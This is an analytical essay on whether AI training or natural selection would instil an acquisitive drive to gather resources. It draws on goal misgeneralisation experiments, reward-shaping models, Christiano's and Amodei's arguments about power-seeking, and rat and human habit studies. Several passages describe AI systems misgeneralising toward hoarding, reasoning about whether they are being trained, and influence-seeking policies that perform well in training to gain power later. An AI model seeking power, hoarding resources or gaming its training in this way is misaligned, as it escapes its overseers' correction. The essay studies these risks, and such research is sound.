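Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useful gene can disappear because its bearer had a weak heart. Training algorithms are designed to credit the particular actions that earned the reward, which should prevent useless gathering from spreading alongside useful work. In practice, though, they can credit useless actions too. In a common method of training language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of each better-scoring answer as a whole,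 including any steps that contributed nothing.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) described the consequence with the Price equation. Here, answers take the place of organisms, and an answer's "fitness" is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of a trait then rises by the covariance between this fitness and the trait. For a trait visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, the equation has no copying term, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

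In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, they rewarded only the quality of the action. A trait with no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. The equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast the rest of a training run. It shows that a habit of acquiring could spread without being rewarded itself, if the system's successful attempts happened to contain more of it.

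### Why the exceptions come late

A habit that earns reward is easier to install, and its exceptions can be hard to learn. Suppose developers train a system on ten equally common tasks and let it gather extra resources before each one. On eight of the tasks, gathering first earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.5. On the other two, the system already has what it needs, so gathering wastes time and earns 0.9 instead of 1.

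| Policy | Reward on the eight tasks | Reward on the two tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gather | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Always gather | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Gather only when useful | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Always gathering earns 0.38 more reward than never gathering, and gathering only when useful earns just 0.02 more than that. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two policies' shares grows by a factor of e raised to the difference in their rewards for each unit of training. The ratio of always gathering to never gathering grows by 46 per cent per unit, while the ratio of gathering only when useful to always gathering grows by 2 per cent.

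Suppose the system starts by following one of three policies on each attempt: never gather (98.9 per cent of attempts), always gather (1 per cent), or gather only when useful (0.1 per cent). The last is rare because the system has difficulty telling the tasks apart. The always-gather policy overtakes the never-gather policy after about 12 units of training, but the gather-when-useful policy needs about 115 units to overtake the always-gather policy. If the developers stop after 50 units, the system follows the always-gather policy in about 79 per cent of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.984 out of a possible 1, which would give them little reason to look for a bad habit.

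The example assumes that the system learns a single policy for all ten tasks. If it learned each task separately, its success on the eight would not affect its behavior on the other two, and nothing would lead it to start gathering there. A neural network falls in between. It uses many of the same parameters for every task, so learning on one affects the others, but it can also learn to distinguish them. How far the habit spreads depends on whether learning carries over between tasks faster than the network learns to tell them apart.

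Developers can change the result by changing the reward. If needless gathering earned 0.5 instead of 0.9, the exceptions would be worth 0.10, and the selective policy would overtake the policy of always gathering after about 23 units. If needless gathering carried no penalty, both policies would average 1.00, and the system would earn no more reward by stopping.

Longer training also helps, because it gives a weak pressure more time to act. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a language model attempted tasks over 100 million times in four weeks. But no amount of training will teach a system exceptions that its tasks never include.

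### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small agent that developed a habit of acquiring. The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It picked up keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. It earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

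With four keys and eight chests, for instance, an agent can open only four chests, so every key is worth collecting. With eight keys and four chests, half of the keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. It earned much less reward than in training.

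The agent had practised on 100,000 different mazes for 200 million time steps, but it lacked experience of having too many keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because picking up keys gave it more frequent successes to learn from than opening chests did. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

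This behaviour is literally acquisitive. It is good evidence that acquisitiveness requires no struggle for survival, but weaker evidence that the agent had a goal. The researchers offer a formal test of whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of a reward or a set of fixed reactions. They applied it to simple grid mazes but not to the key collector, and they say they did not demonstrate an agent that plans internally. A network with no memory of earlier frames may simply have learned to move towards anything that looked like a key.

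### How many exceptions training needs

In a similar experiment with a coin-collecting game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that such a small share is not always enough. They built a simpler version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels and the reverse in exceptional ones. Under standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10 per cent of the levels were exceptional. In another game, where a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than to the dish that usually held it, 1 per cent was enough.

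They also proved a theorem that explains why rare exceptions are dangerous. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels penalise pursuing the wrong goal, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal can still meet this stopping condition, because even total failure on the exceptions lowers its average reward by at most α. Mild penalties make the condition easier to meet. In the ten-task example, the exceptions make up a fifth of the tasks, yet always gathering scores only 0.02 below the best possible average. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often training will produce one.

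As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that keep choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. Applied to the ten tasks, such a method would keep choosing the two on which gathering is wasteful, where the loss is 0.1, instead of spreading training across all ten. The strongest version, which could calculate the best achievable score exactly, remained reliable in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was exceptional. But when it had to estimate that score from the agent's own past successes, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. The agent rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve on them. Developers of a general-purpose assistant would face the same difficulty, since they often don't know how few resources a job needs.

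### Would a language model hoard keys?

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but thinks a system trained on text covering nearly all human knowledge is much less likely to do so. He asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys and got the reply that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for opening chests. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, much as it does in people.

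In the ten-task example, he would be right if the model's general knowledge already led it to gather only when useful in, say, 10 per cent of its attempts and to gather indiscriminately in 1 per cent. The selective policy would then start ahead and stay ahead, and the model would not have to learn the exceptions slowly from a pressure of 0.02. Language models have this advantage over an agent that begins by knowing nothing about keys.

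However, training can stop a model from acting on what it knows. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. As "Alice", it answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. At first it chose each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model became Alice almost every time, its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer B questions.

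The same general pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately built the failure into all of them, so the experiment cannot show how often such failures arise naturally. It does show that reinforcement learning can select among a model's existing behaviours regardless of how well they work in other situations. In another version, training on questions labelled 2025 improved the model on those questions but not on questions labelled 2026, and training on the 2026 questions did not correct it on questions labelled 2027. A habit of acquiring that appeared only in new situations could likewise survive repeated attempts to train it away.

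Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters, and it developed a bad habit that they had not built in. They gave it arithmetic questions, each with four possible answers and a remark that another person had suggested one of them, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no suggestions. Each run used 1,600 questions, with eight attempts at each.

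The researchers then gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. For models whose training suggestions had been right a quarter of the time or less, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect. Following suggestions makes sense for a model that is poor at arithmetic, because a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four answers. The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but the model still learned a shortcut that failed when the suggestions were wrong.

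Following suggestions is different from acquisitiveness, and the model is too small to be the kind Thorstad had in mind, so the result mainly counts against the idea that learning from text is enough to prevent such habits. His argument is strongest where a capable model can easily see that extra resources are useless, as with surplus keys. It is weaker for a job like running a company's servers, where spare capacity is often useful and even an expert may not know how much is enough. There is now direct evidence on how larger models behave when they have real tools.

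### What training might leave behind

A system that gathers resources after training might have a fixed habit, a desire for resources, or a plan that requires them. Alex Turner, who led the 2021 work on optimal policies, argued in 2022 that people should not assume a trained agent wants its reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". The robot may later discover that a button delivers the reward, but this discovery does not by itself give it a motive to seize the button.

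If Turner is right, a system that earned reward by gathering would tend to gather, but not necessarily to do whatever produced the most reward. This fits the key collector, which kept pursuing keys that earned it nothing. Turner's view fits less well if a system already thinks about its training. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of language models reasoning about whether they are in training and which behaviour a likely grading system would score best. If such reasoning regularly precedes reward, training could strengthen it too, and the system might come to aim for a high score.

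Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann worry more about systems that learn goals and then plan to achieve them. They expect training on many kinds of tasks to remove most accidental associations, such as the one between keys and reward. But many real tasks require resources, so the association between resources and reward could survive even highly varied training. A system might then pursue resources for their own sake, as people pursue prestige.

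Planning could then satisfy this desire in ways that never occurred in training. Drawing on the same work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly warn that methods that make a system more capable in new situations could make matters worse if they do not also correct its goals. A system that collects keys is a more serious problem if it can find its way anywhere than if it can find its way through only one kind of maze.

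In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a motive that training might fail to detect. A policy that seeks influence has a reason to perform well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence later. On the ten tasks, it would gather only when useful and earn 1.00, the same as a policy that aims only to do the tasks. Because their rewards are equal, the replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged, and the ordinary policy gradient would favour whichever was more common at the start.

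Christiano feared that influence-seeking might be common among possible policies, because a wide variety of goals would lead to it, while the intended behaviour is a narrow target. This argument relies on counting possibilities, so it has the same weakness as the theorems about reward functions. He also found it reassuring that training changes a policy gradually, so a system may settle into doing roughly the right thing before it understands the world well enough to benefit from seeking influence.

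In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the usual argument that AI systems can learn to seek power through training. It holds that a system trained in many environments where power helps will generalise the lesson. The system may develop an inherent tendency to seek power, or a way of reasoning about tasks that leads it to seek power as a means. Amodei objects that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says the argument assumes that a system pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. He still regards a more moderate version of the argument as sound.

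His objection allows for a system that understands why power would be useful but doesn't seek it. A coding agent might recognise that a bigger budget would improve its chances of finishing a program and still not pursue one, because training may have shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Amodei's critics reply that a system that did pursue such resources would be more powerful, and that somebody else could build it. Their reply concerns what developers will choose to build, and does not show that ordinary training produces such systems by default.

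The two tendencies in Amodei's account would also earn different rewards. A system with an inherent tendency to gather would gather on all ten tasks and average 0.98. A system that reasoned correctly about each task would average 1.00 if reasoning did not reduce its reward, so training would favour reasoning by 0.02. If the time spent reasoning reduced the reward by 0.03 per task, the reasoning system would average 0.97, and training would favour the habit.

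## Which mechanism explains human acquisitiveness

A forager who understood that stored food would keep her children alive through a drought could gather it for that reason alone. If natural selection also made her like having stored food for its own sake, that liking needs an explanation, because a perfect planner wouldn't need it. Two formal models explain why imperfect planners do better with such likings. The experiments on people are less conclusive, since learning and culture can account for much of the evidence.

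### Why selection would install a want for means

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why people care about anything except the number of their descendants. They argued that selection can easily adjust how much an animal likes something, but can hardly supply it with knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, those whose level of liking benefits them most leave more descendants, and none of them has to understand vitamin A. Nobody lives long enough to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births and then benefit from knowing it.

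In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent knows neither number, but from imperfect signals it forms an estimate δ of the difference, *p* − *q*. It values success at 1, and it also gets a satisfaction *y* from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts whenever

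y + δ > 0.

Here *y* is the installed want. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the agent is most likely to succeed if *y* satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0,

where E is the average over all the situations in which the agent's estimate is −y. In words, the agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average. If that is already true whenever the agent estimates no difference, the best *y* is zero. An agent that processed its information perfectly would thus do best with no want for means. One that makes systematic errors will usually do better with some want, or with an aversion if it errs in the other direction.

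In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. Rejecting always gives a one-in-three chance of success, but the agent doesn't know this, and its signal about *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. The best installed want is then 1/3, with these results:

| Agent | Succeeds | Accepts when it should reject | Rejects when it should accept |
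|---|---|---|---|
| No installed want | 50.0% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| Installed want of 1/3 | 52.5% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Perfect information | 55.6% | 0% | 0% |

The want makes the agent more successful even though it triples the share of situations in which the agent takes something it would do better to leave. If the option is a chance to gather food, selection has favoured an agent that often gathers too much, even in the environment where it evolved. In this model, some excess would therefore occur without the mismatch between appetites and changed surroundings that people often use to explain human excess.

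Selection need not produce a separate desire for everything useful. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it need not also like courtship. Similarly, people who like eating and understand granaries need no separate desire to store grain. Whether selection gave our ancestors a desire to store food depends on how badly they misjudged the value of stored food. They plausibly misjudged the risk of famine, because it can follow many generations of plenty, when people have no experience of their own to warn them.

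### Simulated agents that liked opening boxes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward functions that would maximize the fitness of simulated animals. Each agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened the box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the next time step. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The agent's fitness was the number of times it ate.

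Every agent had to find its boxes by reinforcement learning, using a reward function that stayed fixed for life. The researchers tried 54,000 of these functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. They could then compare functions that rewarded only eating with ones that also rewarded something else.

In the more demanding version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It usually gave −0.05 for being hungry, but only −0.01 while a box was half open. Opening an empty box was therefore slightly rewarding. Agents with this function spent half their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned to open them when food appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

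A second experiment showed that such a want can be too strong. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best function based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The benefit was greatest at a small penalty of 0.04. Some functions made water so rewarding that the agents were rarely thirsty but had too little time to eat.

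These agents were learners with short lives, and an agent that could plan might not need extra wants. In a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues built an agent that planned at every step. It foraged in three corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. Each time it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same spot. Its model of the world was also faulty. The model left out where the agent had recently looked and led it to expect worms where it had found them before.

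When the planner was rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. When most of the planner's reward came from doing things it had not done recently, it ate about 409. Singh and colleagues concluded that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of an agent's internal goals as part of its design, and argue that well-chosen goals improve its performance. Designers could therefore install a drive in a machine because they found that it planned badly without one.

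The simulated wants were for opening, drinking and exploring, and none of the agents could store anything. The two models make it likely that selection gave people wants for many means, but they do not show whether a want to accumulate was one of them.

### Earning chocolates that nobody will eat

It is hard to tell in ordinary life whether someone has earned too much, because a person with more than she needs may be saving for retirement or for her children. Christopher Hsee and colleagues removed these reasons in an experiment called "Overearning", which Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes. Participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer and could press a key to interrupt it with a noise like wood being sawn. High earners received a chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners one for every 120. They could then eat what they had earned, but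 knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home. The earning and eating phases each lasted five minutes, according to the procedure that Bownds (2013) quotes.

According to HuffPost, the high earners had predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates on average. They earned 10.7 and ate 4.3. Earning four chocolates would have required listening to 80 noises, but they listened to at least 214. The low earners earned 2.5 chocolates, which required about 300 noises. The high earners earned six times as much chocolate per noise, but the amount of work differed much less between the groups.

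Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", working until one is tired instead of until one has enough. It is a poor rule for deciding when to stop, and people can follow it without wanting chocolate very much. The rule does little harm when returns are low, as they were for the low earners. If our ancestors seldom got much more food from foraging than they could eat, selection for a better rule would have been weak. But a child could also learn the rule from years of schoolwork and chores that end when an adult says so.

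In another study, participants earned jokes and then had to read all of them within three minutes. The ideal number was about 6.6, because people had to read more than that too quickly to enjoy them. One group earned 11.3 on average. Another group, whom the researchers first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and reported being happier. A simple question should not be enough to overcome a strong drive to accumulate, so this result suggests that the first group earned too many jokes mainly because they had not planned.

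Later evidence gives culture a larger part. *Mind over money* (2026) reports three studies in which reminders of money increased overearning and an eight-minute guided meditation made people less susceptible to the reminders. Reminders of money can have this effect only on people who have learned what money is, although a learned cue might still trigger an older tendency. All of these studies use similar artificial tasks, and participants with little to do except press a key may press it out of boredom or because they think the experimenter expects it. The consultancy Aubrey Daniels International argues in *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers* that the original study was too narrow to support such general conclusions. Hsee says only that the result might apply to real life.

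### Money as a tool and as a drug

Selection cannot have given humans a desire for money in particular. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, which Lea and Webley (2006) consider too short a time for significant genetic adaptation, and people from cultures without money quickly start using it when they move to one that has it. Their article, *Money as tool, money as drug*, reviews earlier research and compares two explanations for why money is nevertheless such a powerful incentive.

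According to Tool Theory, people want money only for what it does for them, just as they want a screwdriver. Money buys food and shelter, and it can also impress the neighbours or provide security. Wanting money as a means to these ends is planning, and it explains most everyday interest in money without any special motive.

Drug Theory starts from substances such as morphine, which act on receptors that evolved for other purposes. Lea and Webley extend the idea to things that deceive the senses. Saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't nourish, and a male grayling butterfly will court a cardboard disc. Money may similarly trigger older motives without bringing the benefits for which those motives evolved. Lea and Webley suggest two candidates for these motives: an instinct for trading, which grew out of returning favours, and an instinct for playing with objects.

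*Why Money is Part of Human Nature* (Dean, 2008) summarizes an article which concludes that Tool Theory alone cannot explain everything people do with money. The summary lists research on how people estimate the size of banknotes and how they judge prices in a shared currency ("euro-illusion"). These findings suggest that people do not treat money as a purely abstract means. But they are weak evidence that people want money for more than its usefulness, because someone who misjudges prices in a new currency may just be using an unfamiliar tool badly.

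Learning could also produce a desire for money that goes beyond its use. A child who regularly exchanges coins for sweets may come to like coins. Singh and colleagues review good evidence against a similar explanation of curiosity. Babies explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays appealing without any further link to food, whereas a learned reward loses its appeal unless the link is often renewed. The first kind of evidence isn't available for money, because babies don't know what money is.

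Lea and Webley did not directly test a purely cultural explanation. They treat it as the one that would remain if their biological account failed to convince. Even if Drug Theory is correct, it doesn't show that selection favoured acquisitiveness. The theory relies on instincts for trading and play, so a miser's love of money would be a by-product of these instincts.

### Possessions among the Hadza

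If a strong attachment to possessions owed nothing to culture, it should appear even in people with little experience of markets. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) tested Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. In a classic experiment on the effect, people given either a mug or a chocolate bar refused to swap it about 90 per cent of the time, although people with a free choice picked each about equally often.

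The researchers tested 91 adults in eight camps. Forty-six lived near the village of Mangola, where tourist traffic in the high season had grown from about one car a week in 1995 to 10 to 20 in 2010. The Hadza there sold bows and arrows to tourists and bought food and other goods in the village. The other 45 lived in areas that tourists rarely reached. Each participant received one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and could swap it for the other. The researchers then did the same with two cigarette lighters.

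If owning an item made no difference, people would swap about half the time. People in the isolated camps swapped 53 per cent of the time, but those near Mangola swapped only 25 per cent of the time. To guard against the possibility that people prefer to keep what is already in their hands, the researcher in some camps tossed a coin in front of the participant to assign the item, and handed nothing over until the participant had chosen.

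The two groups are genetically alike and share most of their culture, so the result is good evidence that experience affects how people treat possessions, but it doesn't show which experience is responsible. Apicella and colleagues warn that, besides buying and selling, people in the camps near Mangola had encountered new goods and watched Westerners deal with one another. Nicholas Christakis, one of the researchers, suggested to Yale Daily News that markets might make people suspicious of any offer to trade.

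The endowment effect could still come from an evolved tendency. Apicella suggested that the egalitarian customs of the isolated camps might suppress such a tendency. Other researchers have found the effect in capuchin monkeys, but the results for apes are mixed. In one study, chimpanzees showed it for food but not for toys. The effect is only loosely related to acquisitiveness, however, because a person who refuses to exchange one lighter for another may not want two.

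The Hadza do not store food. They divide what they bring to camp almost evenly, and anyone with two knives can expect others to ask for one. Apicella and colleagues think the Hadza may be the best available model of how our ancestors lived, though they note considerable debate about this. If ancestral camps shared in the same way, someone who gathered more than enough would have fed her neighbours' children along with her own. Selection for individual hoarding would then have been weak, since hoarders would have left few more descendants than anyone else. But the custom of demanding the surplus suggests that some people do try to keep it.

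### From usefulness to instrumental convergence

Human acquisitiveness thus seems to involve both planning and habits and wants that planning doesn't explain. It is unclear how much of these habits and wants came from selection and how much from learning. If selection did produce a want for resources, someone might argue that it could have done so only because resources were useful, and that a planner that recognised the same usefulness would want them too. On this argument, humans would be evidence for Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence.

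The premise may be only partly true, since under Drug Theory some of the desire for money is a by-product of other instincts. Even if it is wholly true, it shows only that resources helped our ancestors reproduce in many environments, whereas convergence is about many different goals. Ordinary planning is better evidence for convergence. A parent feeding a family, a congregation building a chapel and a candidate fighting an election all need money, as Tool Theory predicts. This supports the claim that resources help with a wide range of human goals, although a machine's goals might lie outside that range.

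The argument fails as a guide to how strongly a planner would want resources. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the true average advantage of accepting is a + bδ, where δ is again the agent's estimate, and the best installed want is

y = a/b.

A small *b* means that the agent's estimate is a poor guide to the real advantage. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the agent's estimates average zero, so accepting raises the chance of success by ten percentage points on average. If *b* is 0.5, the best want is 0.2. If *b* is 0.1, the best want is 1, which is as much as the agent values success. The option is equally useful on average in both cases, but the agent with poorer judgement does best with a want five times as strong. With perfect judgement, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the best want is zero however useful the option usually is. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people cannot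 put off for more than a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have a good reason to.

A powerful human want for resources may therefore reflect our ancestors' poor judgement as much as the value of what they gathered. A planner with good judgement would gather as much as it calculated would best serve its goal, which could be less than a person would take or far more. A planner with poor judgement might not pursue a useful means at all. Exploring was worth about 400 worms to the worm-eating agent, but it hardly explored when eating was its only reward, because nothing in its model indicated that exploring would help.

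Human planning may contain errors that selection favoured. People routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that selection can make satisfaction depend on what a person has already experienced. A person who foresaw this adjustment might make worse choices about the future, and overestimating the satisfaction reduces that problem. Someone might then plan for years to buy a larger house, enjoy it less than she expected, and start planning for a larger one still. A planner without this error might have stopped at the first house.

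The persistence of human wants is no better a guide. Singh and colleagues contrast installed rewards with "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and whose influence fades as the agent learns. In the version with empty boxes, a shaping reward could easily have faded before the food arrived. The best reward function made opening boxes attractive for the agent's whole life, including 10,000 steps when opening them gained it nothing. Selection can therefore favour a want that persists for a long time without any evidence to the agent that it is useful, whereas a planner keeps an instrumental subgoal only while it expects the subgoal to help.

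## Whether planned subgoals adapt to circumstances better than installed drives

An instrumental subgoal should disappear as soon as the agent learns that it no longer serves the goal, whereas an installed drive should persist until further learning or selection removes it. This is why the planner at the pumping station stopped fetching batteries when it learned of the permanent power supply, while the collectors continued as before. The claim concerns how an agent responds when resources become less useful, so it does not imply that planners gather less overall. It also covers only changes that the planner knows about, so the planner would have kept fetching batteries if nobody had told it about the new supply.

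Psychologists studying animals have tested a closely related distinction between actions aimed at an outcome and habits triggered by a situation. A habit is simpler than a drive such as hunger, but it is also installed, by past learning.

### Making a reward worthless

Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions produce. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that, under Tolman's theory, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food should press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing stops producing it. A rat that has only Thorndike's link should keep pressing in both cases, at least until further experience weakens the link.

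In the standard test, outcome devaluation, an animal learns to work for a food and the experimenter then makes the food worthless to it. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an early success by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When the lever was returned, rats pressed it less if they had learned to dislike the pellet they had worked for than if they had learned to dislike the free one.

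No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing led to repulsive pellets. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced the pellets and that the pellets were now repulsive.

According to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), these rats had earned only 100 rewards, 50 at one per press and 50 at an average of one per nine presses. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, all at one per press. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group, but in the second, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, so the heavily trained rats had learned to dislike the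 food but hadn't used that knowledge earlier when deciding whether to press.

Repetition only partly explained why pressing became insensitive to devaluation. Adams gave another group of rats as many pellets as the heavily trained ones, but most came free, with no lever present. These rats earned only 100 pellets by pressing, yet devaluation did not affect their pressing either. The spacing of practice also mattered. Rats that made about 500 presses over two days remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats that spread the same number over ten days did not.

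In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, rats learned to press two levers for pellets. The experimenters then supplied a sugar solution that arrived later if the rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever pressed that lever less, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

Rats also form habits sooner if extra work makes little difference to what they get. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after a delay, so pressing faster soon stops helping. Rats trained on interval schedules can become insensitive to devaluation after relatively little practice. Perez and Dickinson argue that an animal learns what its action achieves from the correlation between how fast it works and how fast rewards arrive. If they are right, an agent that always gathers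 the same amount has little opportunity to learn what gathering achieves.

### Stored values and tree search

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained these results by proposing that the brain estimates an action's value in two ways. One is to store a single number that summarises the reward that has tended to follow the action. The other is tree search, in which the brain works through what each action would lead to and how good the result would be.

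Suppose that a rat has a stored value *V* of 1 for pressing the lever. After each press it receives a reward *r* and changes *V* by a tenth of the difference:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

If the rewards stop, *r* is 0 and each press multiplies *V* by 0.9. The stored value is 0.53 after six unrewarded presses and 0.48 after seven, and it falls below 0.1 after 22. A planner calculates the value of pressing by multiplying the probability that it brings the pellet, which is 1, by the value of the pellet. Once the planner knows the pellet is worth 0, its estimate is 0 before it presses again.

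The stored number contains no information about which food the action produces, so making the food repulsive doesn't change the number. The number falls during the test because no food arrives, but it falls equally in rats that still like the food, which is why experimenters compare the two groups.

Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because a single new fact changes the estimate for every action that depends on it. But it takes time and memory, and each further step adds error. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on either tree search or a stored value, whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, this is usually tree search. After long practice at a simple task, the stored value may become the better guide to an action several steps from the food.

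Their simulation also reproduced some exceptions. When rats could perform two actions that each earned a different food, they stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, because their experience was divided between the two actions. Actions close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, also stayed sensitive, though the evidence for this from rats is weaker.

Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation even after training that would normally create a habit. Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. In another experiment Nelson describes, switching off a neighbouring region restored sensitivity in heavily trained rats. Those rats evidently still knew what pressing produced, but the habit had been controlling their behaviour. Nelson also found that changing the schedule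 or size of the reward could make heavily trained rats sensitive again.

An agent can have both a habit of acquiring and a plan under which it would stop. Which of the two controls its behaviour can depend on how long its circumstances have been stable.

### Five attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people were less sensitive to devaluation after three days of practice than after one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five experiments that failed to produce such an effect, including two that closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

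| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

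The experimenters devalued the outcomes by disconnecting one of the electrodes, removing an earpiece, announcing a stock market crash that made some coins worthless, or letting people eat one snack until they wanted no more. In every experiment people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably weaken this effect. The noise experiment came closest to showing a habit, but its most trained participants were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with moderate training.

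In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other signal. The remaining responses might have been due to habit or caution. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their confidence that the signal was now safe at about 85. Someone who thinks there is even a small chance of a shock has a good reason to press a pedal, because pressing takes almost no effort.

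De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people lack habits. Three days may be too short to form one, since people in a diary study took 66 days on average. In another study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Healthy people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them when paying attention.

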